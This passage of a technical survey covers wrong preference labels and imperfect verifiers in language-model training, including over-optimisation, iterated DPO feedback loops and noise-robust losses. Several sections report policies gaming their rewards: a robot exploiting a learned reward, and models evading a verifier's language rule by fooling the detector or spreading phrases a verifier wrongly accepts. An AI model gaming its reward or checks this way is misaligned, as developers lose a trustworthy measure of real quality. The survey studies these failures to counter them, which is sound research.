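At 70 per cent accuracy, about two thirds of a top response's lead is error, but selection still achieves more than half of the possible improvement. In this model, widening the search also never lowers true quality. Quality would fall only with a different kind of error, such as the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier, or with a search that reaches responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

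Random flips also shrink the score differences, which affects the two kinds of search differently. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so uniform shrinking doesn't change which response it picks. In reinforcement learning with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β). With β at 0.1, a true lead of 0.5 multiplies the better response's odds over its rival by 148. If flips at ε = 0.2 shrink the lead to 0.3, the factor falls to 20. The policy stays closer to the reference model, as if the developer had raised β to 0.17. Lowering β restores the factor, but it also magnifies the reward model's estimation errors.

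### A reward that fits the data but fails in use

In an early study with simulated robots, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how misleading a good fit can be. They fitted reward functions to comparisons between recorded movements. They knew the formula for the true rewards, so they could check both the learned reward and the robot trained on it.

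Some policies failed even though their reward models were trained on error-free labels. In a task where a robot feeds a person, the learned reward ordered 97.6 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded in only 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 99 per cent for one trained on the true reward. In nearly all the recorded movements, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore tracked the signed distance to the mouth and kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the head. In an itch-scratching task, a robot trained on a learned reward with 92.8 per cent accuracy succeeded in 1.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 97 per cent for one trained on the true reward.

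Tien and colleagues then drew labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and in one set of runs just under 3 per cent of pairs were mislabelled. They compared the learned reward with the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best. The table gives results for the feeding task, where a lower distance means the learned reward is closer to the true one.

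| Situations used for the comparison | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the training data | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| Those reached during optimisation | 0.130 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from mislabelled data was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it where the robot ended up. A developer who compared the two rewards on held-out pairs from the original data could have chosen the worse one.

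The differences are small and come from one task with three random seeds. The noisy reward also drew the robot further from the training data in three of four comparisons. It is unclear why such a small number of wrong labels mattered. If random errors only made each label less informative, more pairs should have helped, but Tien and colleagues found that adding noisy pairs seemed to make performance worse. Their reward functions were small networks with at most a few dozen inputs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

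### Over-optimisation with flipped labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested flipped labels in language models. They adapted a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human annotators and labels the pairs for smaller reward models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the smaller reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Coste and colleagues trained the smaller models on pairs from 46,000 prompts, once with the gold labels and once with 25 per cent of them flipped. They chose that rate because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of pairs or more.

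They then optimised with best-of-N, up to N = 12,500, and with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Using a single reward model led to over-optimisation with or without flipped labels. With flipped labels, preventing over-optimisation in PPO through the Kullback-Leibler penalty alone required a penalty weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

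Combining five reward models improved the final best-of-N result by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with flipped ones. The five models trained on the same pairs and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. With flipped labels, averaging the five scores still led to over-optimisation, but using the lowest score didn't. In PPO, using the lowest score with a small penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimisation without notably reducing performance.

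Because all five models learned from the same wrong labels, the gain must come from errors that differ between networks. Some of these errors could come from memorisation, since the models made five passes over the data and may have memorised different flips. If the labels had consistently favoured long responses, all five models would probably have learned that preference, and even the lowest of their scores would have rewarded length. The experiment didn't test this because it used only random flips.

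### Reward-model accuracy and policy quality

Wen and colleagues measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy it produces. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they divided the improvement in true score from optimising the copy by the improvement from optimising the true model. If the first improvement is 3 points and the second is 4, the ratio is 0.75.

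The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies, and the most accurate reward model often did not produce the best policy, especially under PPO. Expected calibration error was a much worse predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06 in a related test.

In the normal model, accuracy would determine the outcome exactly, so the weaker correlations suggest that real errors have a different structure. Wen and colleagues saw this directly in best-of-N. When they treated the model trained on unflipped labels as the truth, the true score hardly fell as N increased. When they instead used the model trained with 15 per cent of labels flipped, the true score fell noticeably for nearly all the copies.

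The choice of test pairs also mattered. The most predictive tests compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-N, and very good responses with middling ones for PPO. This is probably because PPO changes the policy more and its responses end up near the top of the scale. Accuracy on other parts of the scale is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the comparisons that training will depend on.

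The ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in their random flips. Commercial or open reward models can also differ in systematic biases, such as giving higher scores to longer responses or bold text. Accuracy may predict policy quality less well for these models, because two equally accurate models can reward different shortcuts.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) identifies another problem with benchmark accuracy. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, while benchmarks often use other prompts and other models' responses. Taking test responses from the starting policy doesn't reliably fix this. When Wen and colleagues did so, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. Such a test is also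 on-policy only at the start of training, so it may miss responses the policy learns to write later.

Other recent results suggest that the accuracy of a judge or reward model only roughly predicts the quality of the policy it trains. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which judges with accuracy of 81 per cent or less made a policy worse, while those with 92 per cent or more improved it. In another study, a checklist judge trained better policies than specialised reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench. Process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, can fail badly when a policy is optimised against them. When one was used to reward whole solutions, a small policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71 to 31 per cent.

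Despite these failures, a search won't necessarily over-optimise. In the tests by Gui and colleagues described earlier, best-of-N with up to 32 responses rarely made the selected answers worse. Coste and colleagues searched through as many as 12,500 responses. A reward model that is safe for mild selection may still fail under a much wider search or a long run of reinforcement learning.

### What a flipped pair does in DPO

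DPO has no separate reward model to search, but a wrong label affects the policy directly. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of

β · σ(−m)

where m is the chosen response's implied lead, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. Suppose a judge prefers response 2 to the baker's problem, which ends in 28, to response 4, which says "eighteen". The update makes the wrong answer more likely relative to the right one, even if both become less likely.

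At the start of training, m is 0 for every pair, so correct and flipped pairs have equal weight. If similar pairs would produce the same update when labelled correctly, and 20 per cent are flipped, then 80 of every 100 updates go in the right direction and 20 go in the opposite direction. The net update is 60 per cent of the update from clean labels, which is the factor 1 − 2ε again.

Flipped pairs gain influence as the policy improves, because their labels increasingly contradict its implied scores. At ε = 0.2, the correct and flipped pairs balance when the better response's implied score is 1.39 higher than the worse one's, the same limit as for a reward model. With β at 0.1, the probability of the better response relative to the worse one has by then grown about a million-fold, so the policy can still change greatly despite random flips. A policy that can tell the pairs apart can also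 memorise individual flipped labels, and the correct pairs then no longer offset the flipped ones on those prompts.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee for DPO and two related losses. It covers random flips at a constant rate, and the paper has a similar result for labels that become less certain as the two responses get closer in quality. The guarantee limits how often the trained policy's implied scores put a new pair in the wrong order. Let n be the number of training pairs, d the size of the model's final internal state (4,096 in Llama), and γ a measure of how tightly these states cluster. With high probability, the share of misordered pairs is at most

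c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

for some constant c, as long as

ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log n / n) )

The O notation omits another constant. The first bound doesn't contain ε, so noise below the threshold doesn't weaken the guarantee. With more pairs, the threshold approaches one half. For example, if both γ values were 0.2 and the omitted constant were 1, the threshold would be 0.17 with 10,000 pairs and 0.38 with 100,000, but the theorem would give no guarantee with 1,000.

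The proof needs strong assumptions. Prompts must fall into two sufficiently separated clusters, and the model's internal states for them must follow a particular distribution on a sphere. There are only two possible responses, both single tokens, and the preferred response differs between the clusters. Training must stop while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Im and Li checked the geometry on short statements about an AI system's persona and found that Llama's internal states had almost equal lengths and pointed in similar directions.

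That check supports the geometry but not its application to ordinary preference pairs, whose responses are long and differ in many ways. The theorem also does not cover the text the policy writes. A policy can order 99 per cent of pairs correctly and still write poor responses that appear in none of those pairs.

Few experiments have measured the loss at a known flip rate, and their results are inconsistent. Im and Li cite Gao and colleagues (2024) for evidence that performance can be highly sensitive to label noise and that the effect varies between datasets. Three experiments described earlier also give a rough idea, although none was designed to measure the effect of random flips. The size-based labels used by Geng and colleagues did no worse than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of them. In Huang and Goyal's experiment, reversing about three in ten of a reward model's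 labels cut Llama 3.2's win rate by about half and Llama 2's by less than one point. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the policy ended slightly above its starting accuracy even when the preferred answer in every pair was wrong, possibly because it learned something other than correctness from the pairs.

The true error rates in the first two studies are uncertain because another model supplied the reference labels. The reversals in those studies also depended on the writer's identity, so they were systematic rather than random. These results therefore can't show how much harm a given rate of random flips does, but they do show that the rate alone doesn't predict the harm.

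### The verdict as the reward

When the verdict is the reward, the effect of random errors is easier to derive. A right response earns an average reward of 1 − f−, and a wrong one earns an average of f+. The difference is

(1 − f−) − f+ = 1 − f+ − f−

With a perfect verifier, the difference would be 1. Methods such as GRPO subtract the average reward of all responses to the same prompt, which removes any constant but leaves this difference. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J = 1 − f+ − f−, where f+ and f− are the verifier's two error rates. If both equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for flipped labels.

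In the earlier MATH-500 comparison, J is 0.90 for the rule checker and 0.50 for the language model. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors can change. On a prompt that the policy solves 20 per cent of the time, the language model's errors increase the standard deviation, so the final signal is about 40 per cent of what it would be without errors.

In theory, a policy learns more slowly as J falls towards 0, learns nothing at 0 and gets worse below it. *Checking the Checkers* reports experiments that broadly agree. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 76 per cent without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, where J is still 0.4. In another study, with a fixed number of passes over the data and a Kullback-Leibler penalty, random flips lowered scores by 0.2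 to 30.7 points. False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives at the same J. On a code-generation task with J at 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when false positives were more common and 16.0 when false negatives were, compared with 20.8 with a perfect verifier.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

J describes errors that do not depend on the response's content. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compared such errors with systematic ones in arithmetic problems, where an exact checker could track true accuracy throughout training. Its two policies, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20 per cent accuracy and reached about 90 per cent when trained with correct rewards.

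Random errors at moderate rates and systematic false negatives mainly delayed learning. In one extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in the policy's usual language, so f− began close to 100 per cent. Both policies learned to get round this rule and then improved, although one got round it by producing text that the language detector misclassified.

Systematic false positives had more serious effects. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, accuracy rose at first and then stalled. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly every response, so the rewards no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy also plateaued when the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained a harmless habit of phrasing. It collapsed when the phrase accompanied a worse way of solving the problems. In these last two cases, *Checking the Checkers* reports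 final accuracies of 64.3 and 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a perfect verifier.

The starting error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer false positives at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse final accuracy. The policy apparently learned from the one-sided rule to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

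To find out when a feature becomes dangerous, the researchers varied the short phrases that triggered false acceptance. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding a common phrase tended to cause a collapse if the phrase was associated with worse responses and a plateau if it was associated with better ones. Rare phrases associated with worse responses usually disappeared during training, but those associated with better responses could spread along with correct answers and then cause a plateau.

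The experiment shows that these outcomes can occur with deliberately chosen errors. Zhang studied the natural errors of a real test suite, training two copies of a 1.5B coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, which accept some wrong programs, and the other using the much larger set of extra tests. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds.

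The model trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward than the other model. On held-out tasks, scored with the extra tests, the other model scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.75 points. Both models improved over their starting point. The extra reward was therefore almost entirely measurement error, and training on it did little detectable damage.

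The policy also didn't learn to exploit the weak tests more often. False positives remained a roughly constant share of the rewarded programs, even when training continued to 800 steps. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. On the tasks that a check before training had marked as weak, 46 per cent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2 per cent on the others. The errors depended on the task, and the wrong programs shared no trick that the policy could carry from one task to the next.

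The results don't rule out harm in larger models or longer runs. Zhang tested policies of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In an exploratory analysis, performance on held-out tasks with weak tests improved slightly less under the weak reward, but that finding depended on a few tasks and didn't replicate cleanly in two other model families.

### From verdicts to preference pairs

The factor J also applies to pairs. Let p be the share of the policy's responses that are right and q the share that the verifier accepts. If the developer pairs a random accepted response with a random rejected one, the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of inverted ones is

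J · p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

With the earlier rates (f+ = 0.05, f− = 0.10 and p = 0.2), q is 0.22 and the result is 79 per cent, matching the earlier table. The result is positive whenever J is positive, so a verifier informative enough for reinforcement learning also produces pairs that favour right answers on average.

The results on training outcomes carry over less directly, and the following points are inferences. Reinforcement learning can overcome random errors with more training because the verifier judges new responses at every step. A fixed set of pairs has a fixed number of labels, so an error that only delays reinforcement learning could permanently limit a policy trained on those pairs, unless the developer makes more.

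A plateau or collapse is less likely in a single round of DPO. In reinforcement learning, a rewarded feature becomes more common, earns more reward and becomes more common again. DPO on stored pairs lacks this loop, because the pairs stay the same while the policy changes. The policy can still learn the feature, as Qian's policy did when its training pairs favoured short essays, but the ranker doesn't reward it again.

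Fitting a reward model to the same pairs restores the loop. If wrong answers with a certain feature often pass the verifier, the reward model can learn to score that feature highly, and reinforcement learning can then make it more common. This could happen even after the developer repairs the verifier, because the error is now in the reward model's weights. The experiments on bold text and lists support the first step, that a reward model can learn to favor a feature, since a few hundred consistent pairs were enough to bias one. As in the arithmetic study, whether the feature then causes a plateau or a collapse would plausibly depend on how often the policy produces it and whether it goes with worse responses.

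Some direct evidence supports extending the distinction between random and systematic errors to preferences. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of preference-based reinforcement learning in which errors tied to features substantially degraded the performance of a leading noise-robust method in some settings. A method without explicit noise correction often did better.

### When the new policy supplies the next round

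DPO also has a feedback loop when it runs in repeated rounds, with the updated policy generating the next set of responses. Whatever the ranker wrongly favoured in one round is then more common in the next round's responses.

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. In the first round, 10 per cent of wrong answers contain it. Assume each round of training triples the odds that a wrong answer contains the phrase, while the policy's success rate stays at 20 per cent. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions.

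| Round | f+ | J | Right over wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.50 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 0.25 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.10 | 22% | 78% |

The verifier never rejects a right answer, so no pair is ever inverted and the label error rate ε stays at zero in every round. But in every pair with two wrong answers, the chosen answer contains the phrase and the rejected one doesn't, so a growing share of the data trains the policy to write the phrase. A developer who measured the verifier before the first round would have found an f+ of only 10 per cent.

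In practice, the right-over-wrong pairs would also make the policy more accurate, which could slow the decline. The phrase stops becoming more common once nearly every response contains it, because few pairs can then differ in whether they contain it. A preference for length has no such limit, because responses still vary around the new, longer average and the ranker can keep choosing the longest.

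Random errors don't build up this way. If the errors in each round are independent, the next round is as likely to correct a wrong lesson as to repeat it. Errors that recur on the same prompts, such as those from a wrong answer key, don't average out, but they may not spread either. Zhang's weak tests accepted the same wrong programs throughout training without making them more common.

As the policy improves, false negatives also make up more of the rejected responses, even if f+ and f− stay constant. At the rates used earlier, two thirds of the rejected responses are right once the policy solves a prompt 95 per cent of the time, so most pairs no longer contrast a right response with a wrong one. If the false negatives depend on format, later rounds mostly train the policy to change its format.

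The closest experimental evidence comes from tests of verifiers on responses from different models and from reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier, working without reference answers, rejected a falling share of wrong responses as the models writing them got stronger, from 68 down to 17 per cent. During training with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 per cent. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

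The risk is greater when the policy also supplies the labels. In one run described in the survey, the policy's majority answer served as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. The policy was becoming more consistent, so its answers matched the majority answer more often, even when that answer was wrong.

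If the developer ranks responses with a reward model and never refits it, the model's errors are likely to grow with each round, because the new responses differ more and more from its training data. Labelling some of the new responses and refitting the model can correct scores that were too high, but only if the new labels are correct. If the reward model and the judge that supplies the labels both favour long answers, the refitted model will still favour them in the next round.

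## Finding and correcting wrong labels

A developer who suspects wrong labels can change the loss, estimate which labels are wrong, remove or reverse suspicious pairs, or collect new labels. Some of these remedies require only the overall error rate, while others require evidence about each pair.

### Losses that need the error rate

Suppose random errors flip each label with the same probability ε. Let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the loss when the chosen response scores m higher than the rejected one. With the opposite label, the loss would be L(−m).

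Label smoothing, called cDPO when applied to DPO, mixes the two:

(1 − ε)·L(m) + ε·L(−m)

Smoothing stops the lead from growing without limit. At ε = 0.2, the loss on a single pair is lowest when the lead is 1.39. But smoothing doesn't undo the flips. In the earlier example, flips reduced response A's share of wins from 90 to 74 per cent and its fitted lead from 2.20 to 1.05. Smoothing lowers the target share to 64 per cent, which shrinks the fitted lead further, to 0.59.

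The unbiased loss, often called rDPO, subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε)·L(m) − ε·L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Take one pair at ε = 0.2, and suppose the model gives the better response a lead of 2.

| Label | Probability | Ordinary loss | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 0.13 | −0.54 |
| Reversed | 20% | 2.13 | 2.79 |
| Average | | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The unbiased loss averages 0.13, the same as if every label were right, but it has a higher variance than the ordinary loss. Its two possible values are m/(1 − 2ε) apart, which is 3.33 here compared with 2 for the ordinary loss, and this distance grows without limit as ε approaches one half. The next table keeps the lead at 2, and its last column gives the number of such pairs needed to estimate the average loss with a standard error of 0.1.

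| ε | Loss if label is right | Loss if reversed | Standard deviation | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.12 | 2.38 | 0.75 | 56 |
| 0.2 | −0.54 | 2.79 | 1.33 | 178 |
| 0.3 | −1.37 | 3.63 | 2.29 | 525 |
| 0.4 | −3.87 | 6.13 | 4.90 | 2,400 |
| 0.45 | −8.87 | 11.13 | 9.95 | 9,900 |

The unbiased loss has no lower limit on a single pair, so a network that memorises its labels can keep reducing the loss by widening the leads, including those on reversed pairs. The loss also fails if the developer sets ε too high. With a true ε of 0.1, a response that wins 90 per cent of the time is chosen in 82 per cent of labels. If the developer assumes 0.2, the model's target win rate becomes (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or 103 per cent, and the lead grows until training stops. Setting ε too low only leaves some of the shrinkage in place.

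Forward correction converts the model's probability σ(m) into the probability of the observed label, ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m), and uses the negative logarithm of that as the loss, which never exceeds −log ε for one pair. With enough data, it recovers the true 90 per cent. It also reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model. At ε = 0.2, if the model scores the chosen response 4 points below the rejected one, the gradient with respect to m has magnitude 0.05, compared with 0.98 under the ordinary loss. However, the model also learns little from such a pair when the label is right and the model is wrong.

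Similar corrections exist for verifier rewards in reinforcement learning. Subtracting f+ from each reward and dividing by J gives right responses an average reward of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0. A forward version needs only f− and gives each accepted response a weight of f− and each rejected one a weight of −(1 − f−), so right responses have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones an average of −J. If the error rates are the same for all responses, both corrections change the size of the average update but not its direction, and GRPO's rescaling cancels them. Neither correction addresses the main fault in verifier-labelled pairs, which is that far more of them are uninformative than inverted.

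In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) compared several training losses after reversing 20 to 40 per cent of labels. They trained Llama-2-7B on summaries (TL;DR) and on dialogue (HH), then had GPT-5.1 compare each policy's responses to 800 prompts with those of a policy trained with plain DPO. Each win-score in the table is 1 plus the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, so 1 is a draw. Dr.DPO is a distributionally robust variant of DPO, and "learned weights" is the researchers' own method, explained below.

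| Method | TL;DR, 20% | 30% | 40% | HH, 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Unbiased loss | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr.DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Learned weights | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

In all six settings, the unbiased loss outperformed plain DPO, which outperformed label smoothing. The extra shrinkage from smoothing could explain why it did worse, in which case a lower β might have helped, but the experiment doesn't test that.

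The unbiased loss may do worse when no labels are deliberately flipped. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) trained Llama3-8B with several losses on four public datasets, without adding label noise. On all four, models trained with rDPO, which they describe as robust to noise, had a lower average reward than models trained with plain DPO (4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF, for example). These datasets already contain wrong labels, so the result doesn't show how rDPO compares with DPO on perfectly clean labels.

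### Using the policy's own scores

A single error rate treats every label as equally suspect. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, instead use the policy under training to decide whether each label is right ("clean"), reversed ("flip") or uninformative ("tie"). Their method compares the chosen response's implied lead m with the running mean μ and standard deviation s of recent leads:

z = (m − μ)/s

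The method then calculates three weights and rescales them to sum to 1. The clean weight is proportional to e^(z/τ), the flip weight to e^(−z/τ) and the tie weight to e^(−|z|/τ′), each multiplied by a starting weight. The constants τ and τ′ control how sharply the weights respond to z. The clean part of the loss is L(m), the flip part is L(−m), and the tie part is log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest when neither response leads.

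Suppose the starting weights are equal and both constants are 1. A pair with z = −2 gets a flip weight of 0.96, so the update mostly reverses its label. At z = 0, each explanation gets a weight of one third, so the method uses the ordinary DPO loss. It also uses this loss during a warm-up period, because the policy's early scores are little help in identifying wrong labels.

The method can wrongly treat an unusually close pair as a reversed one. If recent leads average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair on which the policy is indifferent has a lead of 0 and therefore a z of −2. The reported weights suggest that this happens. The flip weight averaged 0.27 when Cho and colleagues reversed 5 per cent of labels and 0.47 when they reversed 30 per cent. The weights rise with the share of wrong labels, but they aren't calibrated estimates of ε, and Cho and colleagues warn against treating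 them as an audit of the data.

In a run with 20 per cent of labels reversed, the average flip weight was 0.47 on the reversed pairs and 0.20 on the rest. Ranking pairs by this weight gave an AUROC of 0.73 (chance is 0.5). The weights are useful for adjusting updates, but they can't reliably identify individual wrong labels.

The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's win rates against plain DPO trained on the same data, averaged over three benchmarks. ROPO combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering. RE-PO estimates whether each label is right or reversed but has no option for ties.

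| Method | Nectar, no added flips | 20% | 30% | ORPO-mix, no added flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
| RE-PO | 46.0 | 49.4 | 55.1 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Dr.DPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.9 |

Without added flips, PLC-DPO roughly matched plain DPO on these two datasets, while ROPO lost about three quarters of its comparisons on Nectar. PLC-DPO's advantage with 30 per cent added flips comes partly from plain DPO getting worse on the same labels. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark without added flips, PLC-DPO's average win rate was 60.5 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for the next-best method.

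Some results are noisy. Cho and colleagues retrained plain DPO with three random seeds and compared each model with their fixed DPO reference on the 80-question Vicuna benchmark. The retrained models won only 41.3 per cent of comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. A gain of a few points on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

In tests on a smaller model, the option to flip labels accounted for most of the benefit. Removing it lowered the average win rate from 59.0 to 51.6 per cent, while removing the tie option lowered it only to 57.6. Removing the warm-up and the confidence check lowered it to 48.9. The tie option may matter more for data with many equal pairs, such as verifier labels on hard prompts. Replacing 30 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored responses increased PLC-DPO's lead over plain DPO from 8.3 to 18.5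 points.

### Learning a weight for each pair

Qu and colleagues weight each pair without changing its label. Suppose response A truly beats response B 90 per cent of the time, but only 74 per cent of labels favour A. The true odds are 9 to 1, while the observed odds are 2.8 to 1. Giving labels that favour A about 3.2 times the weight of labels that favour B restores the true odds. In practice nobody knows the right ratio, so a small network predicts each pair's weight from the two responses' implied scores.

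To train this network without clean labels, Qu and colleagues reword prompts by translating them into Chinese and back into English. After a trial update to the policy, they take the pairs on which it prefers one response with at least 60 per cent confidence and test whether it still prefers that response when the prompt is reworded. The network learns to favour weights that make these preferences consistent.

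On summaries with 20 per cent of labels reversed, the average weight was 0.72 for correct pairs and 0.33 for reversed ones. The difference shrank as errors became more common. On dialogue with 40 per cent reversed, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network could barely distinguish the two groups. The win-score in that setting matched Dr.DPO's. All the data in the main comparison has added flips, so it doesn't show whether the weights hurt performance when labels are mostly right.

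Consistency is only an indirect signal of correctness, because a policy that always prefers the longer response gives the same verdict after any rewording of the prompt, even when that response is worse.

### Guarding against a wrong probability

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that each pair has a stated probability q that one response is better, for example from a judge. Their method, DPO-PRO, looks for the probability within an allowed range around q that gives the policy the highest loss, and trains on that. If the policy already prefers the response to which q refers, the replacement is

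q − √(ρ·q(1 − q))

with a minimum of 0. If the policy prefers the other response, the square root is added and the maximum is 1. The constant ρ sets the width of the range.

At ρ = 0.1, if the policy prefers the response that q favours, a q of 0.7 becomes 0.56 and a q of 0.99 becomes 0.96. The policy can therefore become confident only on pairs where the judge was confident. With ordinary labels, q is 0 or 1, so the square root is zero and the method is the same as plain DPO. To differ from DPO, the method needs stated probabilities or several votes per pair, unless the developer smooths the labels first.

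Kim and colleagues simulated errors on UltraFeedback by mixing each probability with its opposite. The table gives win rates against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | No mixing | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO did better only at 60 per cent noise, where the labels favour the worse response on average and a developer who knew the rate would reverse them. The paper claims that DPO-PRO beat the baselines on reward-model metrics at every noise level, but its results at 30 per cent show both baselines ahead.

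The paper's other test, in which a model designs reward functions for a public-health programme, produced much larger differences. Without added noise, DPO-PRO did much worse than plain DPO, winning 35.3 per cent of comparisons to plain DPO's 55.0. At 30 per cent noise it did much better, winning 63.9 per cent to plain DPO's 45.0. But the worse labels also appear to have raised DPO-PRO's own win rate by 29 points. Robustness can limit a loss from noise, but it doesn't explain such a gain, so the experiment needs repeating.

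### Leaving out labels that disagree with their neighbours

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* uses similar responses as evidence. Its method, SelectiveRM, works on ratings of single responses instead of pairs. Optimal transport matches two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here the sets are the observed ratings and the reward model's predictions. The mismatch between a rating and a prediction is the squared distance between the embeddings of the texts they belong to (lists of numbers that represent the texts' content) plus the error between the rating and the prediction.

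Matching every rating would force the reward model to fit the wrong ones too. SelectiveRM therefore matches only a share κ of the ratings and ignores those that fit worst. Suppose a good answer is rated 0, while the model predicts about 0.9 for it and for similar answers. Any match for that rating would be poor, so the method leaves it out. The best κ in the experiments was roughly 1 minus the error rate, so this method also depends on a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong.

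After the researchers added errors to the training ratings, SelectiveRM lowered the mean squared error on HelpSteer to 0.063, compared with 0.083 without it, and the error on PKU-SafeRLHF to 0.057, compared with 0.089. Forward correction reduced it only to 0.080 and 0.083, respectively. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with the SelectiveRM reward model scored 0.745 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 0.727 when the reward model was trained in the ordinary way.

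The embeddings came from FsfairX, the reward model with the strong preference for bold text. If its embeddings place responses with similar formatting close together, a consistent error in favour of that formatting could look like agreement between neighbours. According to the paper, the method may fail when errors follow a pattern that resembles a real preference.

The paper also estimates how many labels are wrong in five public datasets, using a program called Cleanlab to flag suspicious ones.

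| Dataset | Labels from | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These figures are weak estimates of ε. Cleanlab flags labels that a trained classifier confidently contradicts. A high share of flagged labels can mean that the labels are wrong, that people disagree or that the classifier is poor. A low share can mean that the classifier has learned the labeller's mistakes, so the 6.1 per cent flagged in UltraFeedback doesn't show that GPT-4's ratings were 94 per cent correct.

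### Removing or reversing suspicious pairs

A developer can clean the data before training by removing suspicious pairs or reversing their labels, and can then train with any loss. Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods. Some use GPT-4o as a judge, some use reward models, and some select pairs by other criteria, such as prompt complexity.

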